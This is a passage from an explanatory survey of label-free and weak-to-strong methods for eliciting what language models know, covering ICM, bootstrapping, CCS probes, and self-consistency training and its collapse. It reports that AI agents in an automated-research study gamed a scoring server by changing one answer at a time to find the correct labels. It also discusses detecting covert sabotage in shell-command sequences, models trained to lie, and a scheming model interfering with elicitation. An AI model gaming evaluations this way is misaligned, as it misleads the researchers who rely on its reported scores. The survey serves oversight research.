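Label-free methods leave out the overseer's judgements because those judgements may be wrong. Weak-to-strong generalization instead trains a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels, in the hope that it will learn the intended task without copying the supervisor's mistakes. Wen and colleagues describe unsupervised elicitation as a special case of this problem in which the strong model doesn't use the weak supervision.

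Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by having a small model play the part of the human overseer:

1. They trained a small model on golden labels and measured its accuracy. This is the weak performance.
2. The small model labelled new examples, and a large pretrained model, the student, trained on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on golden labels to find its ceiling.

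The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the weak supervisor and the ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

The PGR is $15/30 = 0.5$ if the small model gets 60% right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 90%. A student that copied all of its supervisor's answers, including the errors, would score 0.

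The students almost always did better than their supervisors. Across 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. But students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot response people prefer, using data from ChatGPT's training. This task is the closest to how companies train assistants, and the one where ICM's results matter most.

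Burns and colleagues improved the results on the language benchmarks by adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak label. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term brings the method somewhat closer to label-free training, because the student relies partly on what it has already learned instead of entirely on the supervisor.

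Students copied some of their supervisors' errors, and copied more as training went on. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language benchmarks, but finding that moment requires golden labels. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. This is encouraging for those worried about the human simulator, but the experiment may understate the risk. A large model has had little reason to learn how a small model errs, whereas future models will probably have learned a great deal about how people err.

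Burns and colleagues also point out that their student models were pretrained on text written by people who were good at these tasks. Superhuman knowledge would not appear in pretraining text in the same way and might be harder to elicit. The same concern applies to ICM, since people write about mathematical correctness, common misconceptions and helpfulness.

More recent work has improved on these methods with help from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand, including a version of unsupervised elicitation that starts from zero-shot labels. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. On a dataset of chat preferences, the best of the four methods recovered 23% of the gap. This is far less than ICM recovered with Llama, but the student was smaller, the label-free method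 was not the full ICM search, and the researchers had designed the datasets to resist shortcuts.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their results. After five days, at a cost of about $18,000, they reached a PGR of 0.97. One of the best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, combined weak labels with CCS. It trained a CCS probe on the student's activations and used the weak labels to decide which side of the probe meant "true", which only requires the labels to be right more often than wrong. It then gave more weight to examples on which the probe and the teacher agreed. Finally, it adjusted the student to make confident predictions that stayed consistent when the order of the two responses was swapped.

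The agents' methods did not train on golden labels, but the agents used scores based on those labels to search for methods. They could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Some cheated by changing one answer at a time to find out which label was correct. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries, but even honest use of the server let the agents choose methods that happened to suit the test data.

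Tests on new tasks are therefore more informative. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding result was about twice that of the best hand-tuned method. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. One of the top methods, tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, improved accuracy by only half a point, which could be chance. The researchers suspect that they drew out the model's existing preferences too crudely, and they tried only one method.

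### Learning from easy questions

Another way to avoid bad labels is to train only on questions that people can answer reliably. The hope, called easy-to-hard generalization, is that the model will also do well on harder questions. Unlike label-free training, this approach lets the overseer use correct examples to show the model what the task is.

An early study, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), found that models trained on easy questions often did as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. It covered models of up to 70 billion parameters and questions ranging from third-grade science to university level. Since labels for hard questions cost more and contain more errors, collecting labels for easy questions could be the better choice.

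Other results have been less consistent. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), models trained to write solutions to mathematics problems had trouble generalising both from easy problems to hard ones and from hard to easy. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence and reports that models trained to evaluate solutions did better. If that difference holds up, an overseer could train a reward model on easy problems and use it to train another model on hard ones.

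Kordi and colleagues themselves found only limited generalization. They measured difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability $a$ and each question a difficulty $d$, and finds the values that best fit the formula

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}$$

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. The researchers sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group at a time, and tested it on the others.

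Training on one group helped most with groups of similar difficulty and less as the difference in difficulty grew. When the difference was large, the trained model sometimes did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, models trained on the easiest group did well on the neighbouring groups, but their performance fell quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range.

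The two studies disagree partly because they define difficulty differently. The 2024 study mostly used human measures such as school grade, while Kordi and colleagues found that such measures are poor predictors of which questions are hard for language models. The human measure is often the relevant one for an overseer, who wants good answers to questions that people can't label. Kordi and colleagues' results are less discouraging for questions that are hard for people but easy for the model, such as those about an author's gender. They also started with models already trained to follow instructions, which leaves less for fine-tuning to draw out than in the pretrained models used for ICM.

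Neither study used questions beyond human ability, because the researchers needed correct answers to score the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises this problem for open-ended research tasks, where even experts struggle to judge the work. Training on easier tasks could remove the need to evaluate the hard ones, but only if developers can predict how the training will carry over. To check that prediction, they would have to get better at evaluating the hard tasks. Label-free methods face the same difficulty. When Canavan and colleagues tested both approaches on deliberately less favourable data, neither was reliable.

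## Which parts of the method do the work

Training can improve a model's answers by eliciting a skill the model learned in pretraining or by teaching it something new. Label-free methods supply no correct answers, so they should do well on tasks that only need elicitation and poorly on tasks that need teaching. Test scores alone can't show whether training elicited a skill or taught it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a hidden skill and a model without it can start from the same zero-shot accuracy, and both can improve with more data.

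*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes the two by their effect on the model's behaviour. Elicitation makes answers the model could already reach more likely, while creation widens the range of answers it can reach. The type of training doesn't determine which one happens. Fine-tuning on very good demonstrations can teach the model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, and reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only make existing behaviour more common.

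Donoway and colleagues measure how much a model absorbs from its training labels in bits. If the model gives a label probability $p$, that label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a label it can only guess at costs 1 bit and one it confidently expects costs almost nothing. The excess description length (EDL) adds up how much more each label cost during training than a new label costs the finished model:

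$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell_{i-1}(y_i) - L_{\text{test}}\right]$$

Here $\ell_{i-1}(y_i)$ is the model's loss on label $i$ after training only on the labels before it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is its average loss on a new label once training is finished.

Suppose a model starts by guessing on yes-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and training makes it 90% accurate and 90% confident, which lowers the loss to 0.47 bits. If this takes 10 examples, the EDL is $10 \times 0.53 = 5.3$ bits. If it takes 500, the EDL is 265 bits. With random labels, the loss stays at 1 bit per label, so the EDL is zero. A low EDL suggests that the model mostly had the skill already, but doesn't prove it, because a single example can sometimes show which of many rules applies. Models also improve early in training just by learning the answer format.

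### Removing one part of ICM at a time

ICM's labels contain errors, but their usefulness seems to depend on more than their accuracy. Wen and colleagues compared them with equally accurate labels whose errors were placed at random, using each set as worked examples in prompts for Llama. ICM's labels did substantially better on every task, and the researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. The survey experiments by Mahbub and colleagues also support this explanation.

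On TruthfulQA, starting with eight random labels led to about the same average accuracy as starting with golden labels, with slightly more variation between runs. Starting with eight wrong labels did only moderate harm.

When the consistency rules were removed, the search almost always ended up giving every Alpaca comparison the same label. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, where the results were only moderately worse. Wen and colleagues concluded that consistency mainly prevents collapse and that mutual predictability is the most important reason for ICM's success. But none of these experiments removed mutual predictability, so they don't show how well the other parts would work without it.

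### Simpler methods come close

Shrivastava and colleagues ran the missing test. One of them, Fabien Roger, had also worked on ICM. They built cheap methods from ICM's other ingredients and measured how much of the gap between zero-shot prompting and golden labels each one recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{zero-shot}}{\text{golden} - \text{zero-shot}}$$

On GSM8K, for example, zero-shot accuracy was about 51%. It rose to about 61% with four randomly labelled examples in the prompt and to about 68% with 16 examples with ground-truth labels. The random labels therefore produced 10 of the 17 points of improvement, or 59%.

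Across GSM8K, Alpaca and TruthfulQA, prompts with random labels recovered 53 to 93% of the gap. Random labels contain no information about the correct answers, so this gain must come from elicitation. The examples show the model what kind of question to expect and that it should reply "True" or "False". On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example came within a point of prompting with golden labels, so much of ICM's improvement over zero-shot prompting on that dataset is easy to get.

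The next part of the method is bootstrapping, which uses the model's answers from one round as worked examples for the next. Shrivastava and colleagues collected zero-shot answers, put eight of them into each prompt to label new examples, and then put up to 128 of those new labels into the final prompts. On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to the level reached with golden labels. On GSM8K, accuracy didn't improve much until the second round.

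Keeping only the model's most confident answers at each round helped on TruthfulQA after one round but made little difference after two. ICM may select answers in a similar way, because its acceptance test could lead it to label easy questions first.

Enforcing consistency was more useful. In each pair of opposite Alpaca comparisons, the researchers marked the one that the model scored higher as True. When a GSM8K problem had several solutions, they marked the highest-scoring one and any others with the same final answer as True, and the rest as False. If no solution scored above a threshold, they marked them all False. Fine-tuning on zero-shot answers corrected this way almost matched fine-tuning on golden labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA.

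With prompting, bootstrapping and consistency together recovered 83 to 100% of the gap. For fine-tuning, the researchers labelled a few hundred examples, trained the model on them, and used the updated model to label the next few hundred. This recovered 91 to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on golden labels. Under the same procedure, labels from prompts with random examples already recovered 62 to 96%.

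None of these methods computes a mutual predictability score, though bootstrapping may still raise it indirectly, because the model predicts each new label from existing ones. The results therefore show that ICM's scoring and slow search are unnecessary on these datasets, but it may still matter that the labels fit together. In the comments on Wen and colleagues' announcement of ICM, a researcher mentoring the follow-up work became more sceptical that mutual predictability explained the results. Another researcher, who was replicating ICM, found that consistency seemed to matter much more.

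The version of ICM for large datasets supports this reading, since it is close to bootstrapping with consistency and works without the original score.

### Problems with the original experiments

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code, so they compared their methods with the scores that Wen and colleagues had reported. Besides the collapse on Alpaca described earlier, they saw label accuracy on the author-gender task rise to about 65% and then fall to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

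The amount of computation ICM needs was another obstacle. It grows with the square of the number of examples, so labelling 256 of them takes at least $256^2/2$, or about 33,000, runs of the model. This took hours with the 70-billion-parameter Llama on four H200 processors. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples from the same dataset in about 40 minutes, and in a few minutes with shorter prompts.

The original prompts also had a small mistake: they ended with a space, but Llama normally treats a space as part of the word that follows it. In its training text, a separate space usually comes before a number. Given "The capital of France is", the model continues with "Paris", but with an extra space at the end it may continue with "1300KM from Spain". Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy a little and accuracy with randomly labelled examples more. The comparison with ICM is therefore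 somewhat unfair to ICM, whose reported scores came from the flawed prompts. The zero-shot scores in the ICM paper may also be too low, which would make ICM's improvement over them look too large.

The author-gender task shows how much this could matter. Shrivastava and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75%, compared with roughly 65% in the original experiment, and they suspect that the prompt format explains part of the difference. At 75%, the model already does far better than the human readers, who scored about 60%, without a label-free method. Golden labels in the prompt raised accuracy to 78%, and one round of bootstrapping was enough to close that gap of about three points.

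On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule leaks golden labels, as the earlier example of the biggest European city without a national government showed. Four cities can't all be the biggest, so a set of examples that marks all four answers True may get a lower mutual predictability score. This can push the search towards the correct answer even if the model has no information about the cities. Shrivastava and colleagues used the same rule to keep their results comparable, so their TruthfulQA scores have the same flaw. The leak probably does not explain most of ICM's success, because removing the consistency rule made the TruthfulQA results only moderately worse.

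### More data helps golden labels more

With about 2,000 training examples, label-free methods nearly match training on golden labels. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many examples, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with about 30,000. Accuracy with golden labels rose by about 10 points. Most of the label-free methods did not improve, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

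The researchers suspect that in larger training runs, golden labels teach the model something new, which its own labels can't do. This would explain why golden labels do better there, but not why label-free runs collapse. The collapse seems to come from the feedback loop, since it disappeared when they generated all the labels once and kept them fixed during training. For zero-shot labels with consistency, however, fixing the labels worked significantly worse on small datasets than relabelling during training. Bootstrapping with fixed labels still gained nothing from the extra data.

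### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Reinforcement learning without labels runs into a similar problem. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, and training treats the most common final answer, $a^*$, as if it were correct. In the notation of *SpeCal* (2026), a method for adjusting training when such answers are unreliable, the reward for solution $y_j$ with final answer $\hat{a}_j$ is

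$$R(y_j) = \mathbb{1}[\hat{a}_j = a^*]$$

An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common answer among the attempts, and 0 if it doesn't. If five of eight attempts end in 12, those five earn a reward of 1, whether or not 12 is right.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives the majority answer, each update moves it towards

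$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. If $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2, a majority answer with probability 0.60 moves towards 0.75, and from there towards 0.86. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula, so a wrong majority grows just as fast as a right one. He and colleagues call this sharpening. They prove that the probability approaches 1, assuming that the majority answer stays the same and that each update makes it more likely.

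They tested this on a small Qwen model with about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding the majority answer worked at least as well as rewarding the correct one. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Careful tuning delayed the collapse, but even with the most stable settings it happened after about 1,000 training steps.

Other rewards that relied on the model's own confidence failed in different ways. When the reward was the probability of the whole solution, solutions became too short, because every extra word lowers that probability. When the reward was low average uncertainty, or entropy, the model repeated itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. He et al. also trained the model with an entropy reward on 25 problems, one at a time. Training changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct in only three cases. In the other 22, the model became more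 confident in the answer it already preferred.

Over 600 steps, training was stable on 128 problems or fewer, but on 512 or more, rewards consistently rose while accuracy fell. In one experiment, the model trained on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. It became more certain of those wrong answers, yet its scores on other mathematics tests improved. Something other than the correctness of the answers must have helped, as with random labels in a prompt.

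### Why many problems can end in one answer

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the effect of dataset size. Take $N$ yes-no problems, and let $z_i$ be how strongly the model leans towards "yes" on problem $i$. In Ding's model, $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$, where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone and $v$ is a tendency that all problems share, such as a general preference for "yes". Under majority voting, the lean changes on average at the rate

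$$\dot{z}_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of a training step, $F(z_i)$ is the push towards the answer the model already favours for problem $i$, and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems. The first term makes the model more confident in each separate answer, but it weakens as $N$ grows because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term moves all the answers in the same direction and does not weaken with $N$.

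If the problems lean equally towards "yes" and "no", the average push is zero. But a slight imbalance grows while most answers are still undecided. With more problems, the answers stay undecided for longer, so the imbalance has more time to grow until every answer is the same. In one simulated setting, this happened above about 536 problems.

Ding then trained a small network to determine whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. In one design, the network scored the digits in both orders and subtracted one score from the other, so swapping the two halves always reversed its answer. The subtraction cancels any general bias toward "yes". None of the runs with this design collapsed, but runs did collapse when Ding added a shared bias back.

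ICM's rule for Alpaca works similarly, especially in the stricter version, which marks exactly one of two opposite comparisons True and so makes uniform labels impossible. This may be why the rule matters so much on Alpaca. But preventing uniform answers is not always enough. When Ding rewarded the ordinary network for balancing "yes" and "no", its answers stayed balanced but followed a pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell to chance.

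These models are very small, and Ding's predictions of collapse from the network's initial state were right in 71% of cases. Most of the errors were missed collapses. The theory identifies a plausible cause of collapse, but developers can't yet use it to determine how much data is safe.

### When the majority helps

Consensus can also guide training without serving as a reward. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) had a model write 32 solutions to each problem and, from those that reached the majority answer, picked the one with the highest confidence. They gave that solution to a frozen copy of the model, which then predicted each next word in all 32 attempts. They trained the original model to make the same predictions without seeing the chosen solution.

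On 83 competition problems, the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 66.0% to 76.5%, compared with 70.3% when the majority answer was rewarded. Showing the frozen copy a known correct solution gave only slightly higher accuracy, 76.9%. Results on individual problems depended on what the majority was before training. In the table, which pools results from three models, a majority is confident if it has at least half of the votes.

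| Majority answer before training | Cases | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct but not confident | 239 | +21.5 points |
| Correct and confident | 875 | +4.3 points |
| Wrong but not confident | 338 | +2.6 points |
| Wrong and confident | 41 | −3.0 points |

The method works best when the model tends towards the right answer but often misses it in a single attempt. Confident errors made up under 3% of cases here, but they could be far more common on questions where the model has learned a widespread misconception from people.

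Gkountouras and colleagues argue that their method does more than sharpen skills the model already has. On the 30 problems of one competition, the model went from solving 14 at least once in 32 attempts to solving 19. This is some evidence for their claim, but 32 failed attempts can't show that the model lacked a skill. A model that solves a problem once in every hundred attempts on average would still fail all 32 about 72% of the time.

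Part of the gain also had little to do with the solutions. When the frozen copy read a solution to a different problem, accuracy still rose to 69.9%, a gain more than a third as large as the full improvement. Freezing the copy was essential, because training collapsed within a few steps when the copy shared the changing weights of the model being trained.

### Where the supervision comes from

Qiu and colleagues attribute the supervision that human labels would otherwise provide to pretraining. In their theory, a set of answers is coherent if it has a high joint likelihood, so the pretrained model can encode it in few bits. If the model is fine-tuned on each answer before it predicts the next, this is the same count of bits that Donoway and colleagues start from, before they subtract the bits that the finished model would need to encode the answers. Choosing coherent labels therefore means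 choosing labels that the model predicts well as it learns. This is useful for elicitation, but it disfavors labels that would teach the model something unexpected.

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem shows that methods that prefer answers with short descriptions have the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy when they measure description length with the model closest to the true source of the data. In practice, this is usually a pretrained model. Qiu and colleagues caution that a better guarantee does not necessarily mean better typical results. They also did not compare coherence with other ways of choosing answers.

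The theory also suggests a limit on how much unlabelled data to use. If the questions on a narrow topic far outnumber the relevant examples from earlier training, coherence may no longer indicate accuracy. This could help explain the failures with large datasets, but so could Ding's shared tendency, and no experiment has yet distinguished between the two explanations. The proposed rule for how much data to use is a conjecture supported only by a heuristic argument.

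In a small test, Qiu and colleagues repeatedly resampled a 1-billion-parameter Llama's answers to 100 GSM8K problems. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but finding that round requires the correct answers. Early versions sometimes collapsed when each round relied only on the previous round's answers. Mixing in predictions based on the original prompt made collapse less common. Like fixed labels or a frozen copy of the model, the mixing keeps some of the training signal from changing along with the model.

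Qiu and colleagues expect false but coherent sets of answers, such as conspiracy theories, to score poorly because they contradict most of what the model learned in pretraining. This argument is weaker for mistakes that are common in the training text. The benchmarks that Shrivastava and colleagues used can't settle the matter, because they had roughly balanced labels, objective answers and no common feature more prominent than the truth.

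## When truth is not the most prominent feature

A feature's salience is how prominent it is to a model in a given set of examples. It depends on the data and the prompt as well as the model. Correctness may be the most salient difference among solutions to arithmetic problems, while the most salient difference among political statements may be which side they come from. In 2023, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* concluded that label-free probes find whatever feature of the activations is most prominent. Its "Banana" and "Shed" experiments showed that adding a word can be enough to change which feature that is.

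Researchers have no separate measure of salience, so they infer it from which features the methods find. Saying that a method found the most salient feature therefore explains little by itself. It explains more if very different methods all find the same feature.

Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary benchmarks favour label-free methods in three ways: truth is the most prominent feature, true and false examples are balanced, and every example has a correct answer. Real tasks may not meet these conditions. Someone searching an AI system's work for sabotage would have mostly harmless examples, and a set of research questions may include some that the model can't answer.

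In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues published tests on datasets that each lack one of these advantages. They compared label-free methods with easy-to-hard methods. The label-free methods included zero-shot prompting, prompts with randomly labelled examples, CCS, PCA and bootstrapping. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it needs much less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. The main easy-to-hard method was a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The models had to judge each example without first writing out any reasoning.

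The researchers still used some correct labels, both to orient the label-free probes and to find the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary GSM8K problems, from which they took activations. A real overseer might not be able to do either, so the results below somewhat favor the probes.

### Features that compete with truth

The first dataset used mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each example showed Llama 3.1 8B a problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the task was to identify the better one. Canavan and colleagues then gave one of the two solutions, chosen at random, a feature unrelated to its correctness.

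| Added feature | What changed | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The prompt says that a professor gave the same answer as this solution | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | The solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Changed by less than 5 points |
| Tense | The solution is in the past or future tense | Changed by less than 2 points |

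The professor is right half the time, so a method that always followed his opinion would be 50% accurate. If a method is normally 80% accurate and follows the professor on a third of the problems, its accuracy falls to $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 50 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 80 = 70\%$. A drop of 10 points can therefore mean that the method follows the professor on a large share of the problems.

A professor's opinion is usually good evidence, and a model that receives one problem at a time has no way to detect that this professor's opinions are no more accurate than random guesses. But a method that adopts experts' opinions will also repeat their errors.

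The next dataset, LIAR, contains real political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each has one label for factual correctness and another for political stance, and the two are uncorrelated. Canavan and colleagues chose which label to ask for by changing one sentence in the prompt to say either that the statement was factually correct or that it was politically left-wing.

All the methods gave answers that matched political stance better than correctness when the prompt asked about stance, and nearly all still did when it asked about correctness. The only exceptions were PCA-based ensembles, which combine many probes. If half the statements are accurate, a method that sorts them perfectly by stance will get only about half the factual questions right.

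This result is more worrying than the one with the professor, because nobody added the political content to mislead the model. It may partly reflect the model's lack of knowledge. A small model can often recognise a left-wing statement from its wording, but it may not know whether a particular claim about a state budget is accurate. Whatever the cause, the method would give an overseer political labels under the heading "factually correct".

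The third dataset, Civil Comments, contains comments from news sites, labeled for traits such as toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, almost every method's answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. Bootstrapping was the exception, and the PCA ensembles that had done well on LIAR failed. Without labels, an overseer could not have known which method to trust on which dataset.

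### When almost every example is safe

If every example has the same correct answer, subtracting the averages, as CCS does, should also remove the information about truth. Canavan and colleagues tested this by varying the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training set from 0 to 100%. With only correct solutions, CCS and PCA did significantly worse than with a balanced set, as expected. But with only incorrect solutions, they did as well as or better than with a balanced set.

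The researchers call this surprising and don't explain it. One possible explanation is that some mistakes are more obvious than others. Suppose one number in the activations measures how correct a solution looks, and it is −1.5 for glaring mistakes and −0.5 for subtle ones. Subtracting the average of −1 leaves −0.5 and 0.5, so the number still varies and a probe can find it. A correct solution at 1 would then become 2 and rank above all the mistakes. If correct solutions all look about equally correct, a training set without mistakes would contain no such variation.

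The second test of imbalance was closer to a real safety task. It used Ctrl-Z, a dataset of sequences of ten shell commands (typed instructions to a computer). GPT-4o mini wrote each sequence while either doing an administrator's task honestly or secretly trying to run a harmless stand-in for malware. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, then measured how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones.

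When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75. That probe was trained only on number comparisons, not on the imbalanced data. Its AUROC was 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B version. CCS reached 0.75 on the 8B model when its training set was balanced.

An AUROC of 0.75 is too low for finding rare attacks. It means a randomly chosen malicious sequence looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen safe one 75% of the time. In a batch of 1,000 sequences with 10 attacks, an average of about 250 of the 990 safe sequences would look more suspicious than any given attack. At an AUROC of 0.87, about 130 still would.

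Scores were already low with balanced data, so imbalance wasn't the only problem. In a blog post about the experiments, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute these low scores to other salient features, such as length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a method that sorted them by length would do little better than chance. The data could also make detection look easier than it is, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A method could therefore classify some sequences correctly by recognising the weaker model's style.

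Another approach uses only safe training examples and looks for anything unusual. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a detector that scores how typical an input is of safe behaviour. This could in principle catch new kinds of attack, but it can also raise false alarms when harmless inputs differ from the training set. The paper warns that operators may then loosen the threshold and let more real attacks through, and advises against replacing supervised safety systems with such methods.

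### Questions without a correct answer

A good method should give uncertain answers when the model doesn't know or when no correct answer exists. To test this with Llama 3.1 70B, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, for example that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. They wanted correct solutions to score very high, incorrect ones very low, and political claims in between.

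To measure this, let $G$ be the scores for the mathematics solutions and $P$ the scores for the political claims, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$. Relative confidence is the share of the total variance that comes from differences among the mathematics scores:

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

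Suppose half the mathematics solutions score 1 and the other half −1. The measure then depends on the political scores as follows:

| Scores for political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half 0.5, half −0.5 | 80% |
| Half 1, half −1 | 50% |
| All 2 | 33% |

Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics. If the political and mathematics scores have the same average, a result below 60% means the political scores are more than four fifths as spread out as the mathematics scores. The methods' scores were therefore about as confident on political claims as on arithmetic.

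CCS and bootstrapping failed in different ways. CCS mostly separated the mathematics from the politics, as in the last row of the table. Bootstrapping ranked the mathematics solutions well but ended up labeling every politically liberal answer correct. Such labels are easy to predict from one another and need not break any logical rule, so coherence alone gives no reason to reject them.

Canavan and colleagues accept that mixing school mathematics with political opinion is unrealistic, and that the sharp contrast made it easy for some methods to sort examples by source. This objection applies more to CCS than to bootstrapping, which treated matters of opinion as fact.

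### Combining probes and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first is an ensemble that adds up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that some track truth. It assumes that truth is among the salient features, even if it isn't the most salient. The probes' directions were either random or taken from the leading PCA components.

Without labels, the probes were weighted by consensus. Each probe was added in turn and got a weight of 1 if it agreed with the existing ensemble on more than half of the training examples. Otherwise it got a weight of −1, which reversed its answers. This keeps probes that point in opposite directions from cancelling out. But if most of the probes track political stance, the consensus will too.

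The second remedy uses labelled easy examples to identify the right feature. One version trains a single probe on the sum of the CCS loss on the hard examples and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones. Another keeps the ensemble but gives each probe $k$ a weight based on its AUROC on the easy examples, $A_k$:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{(A_k - 0.5)/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{(A_j - 0.5)/0.1}}$$

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy examples gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. Probes that separate the hard examples by a feature unrelated to truth should therefore have little influence.

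These methods sometimes did better than the older ones, as the PCA ensembles did on LIAR, but none was reliable across the tests. On the shell commands, adding unlabelled data seems to have made results worse. With mostly safe training data, the easy-to-hard probe reached 0.87 on the larger model, while none of the methods that combined easy labels with the imbalanced data exceeded 0.75. The clustering method of Laurito and colleagues had recovered much of the accuracy lost to random words, but it did not noticeably help CCS or PCA when the prompt included the professor's opinion.

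Easy labels can rule out a competing feature only if that feature sometimes disagrees with the truth on the easy examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a model should report a secret bit, 0 or 1, correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. In conversations with the ally, the true bit always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on those conversations could track either one.

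With a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to the rival every time, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with the rival, ranking nearly every case the wrong way round. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth. The number comparisons used by Canavan and colleagues have a similar limitation, because the true answer to "Is 51 larger than 37?" is also the answer any person would give.

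Even fully labelled data can contain this kind of ambiguity. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that in the training data for several earlier lie-detection probes, the instructions at the start of the prompt were enough to predict the label. The probes could have learned to recognise an instruction to deceive instead of a false statement. The paper's test puts true and false responses under the same instructions.

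Comparing answers to the same question removes some distracting features too. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the model is known to answer correctly. For each question, it subtracts the average activations of the wrong options from those of the correct option, then averages these differences across questions to get a direction. Anything the options share, such as the topic, cancels out. A professor's support for one option would not cancel within a single question, but it would average out over many questions if he were right no more often than chance. The paper presents this as an answer to the worry about salience. The method still relies on known correct answers, and if the popular answer is correct in every question, the direction may track popularity.

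### Training on self-made labels

Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fine-tune any models on the labels, test weak-to-strong methods, or try consistency rules more sophisticated than those in CCS and bootstrapping. They also did not consider a scheming model, which might deliberately interfere with attempts to elicit its knowledge.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), a June study from the UK AI Security Institute, filled part of the first gap. It tested seven methods that train a model to agree with itself. For example, one picks the answer the model is most confident in, and another keeps an answer only if the model repeats it in a different format. The seven don't include CCS or ICM, but like them, they replace human labels with some form of self-agreement.

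Researchers fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways. They then applied each consistency method and checked whether the misbehaviour had become more or less common.

| Misbehaviour | Share of runs in which it became less common |
|---|---|
| Broad harmful behaviour learned from narrow bad examples | 72% |
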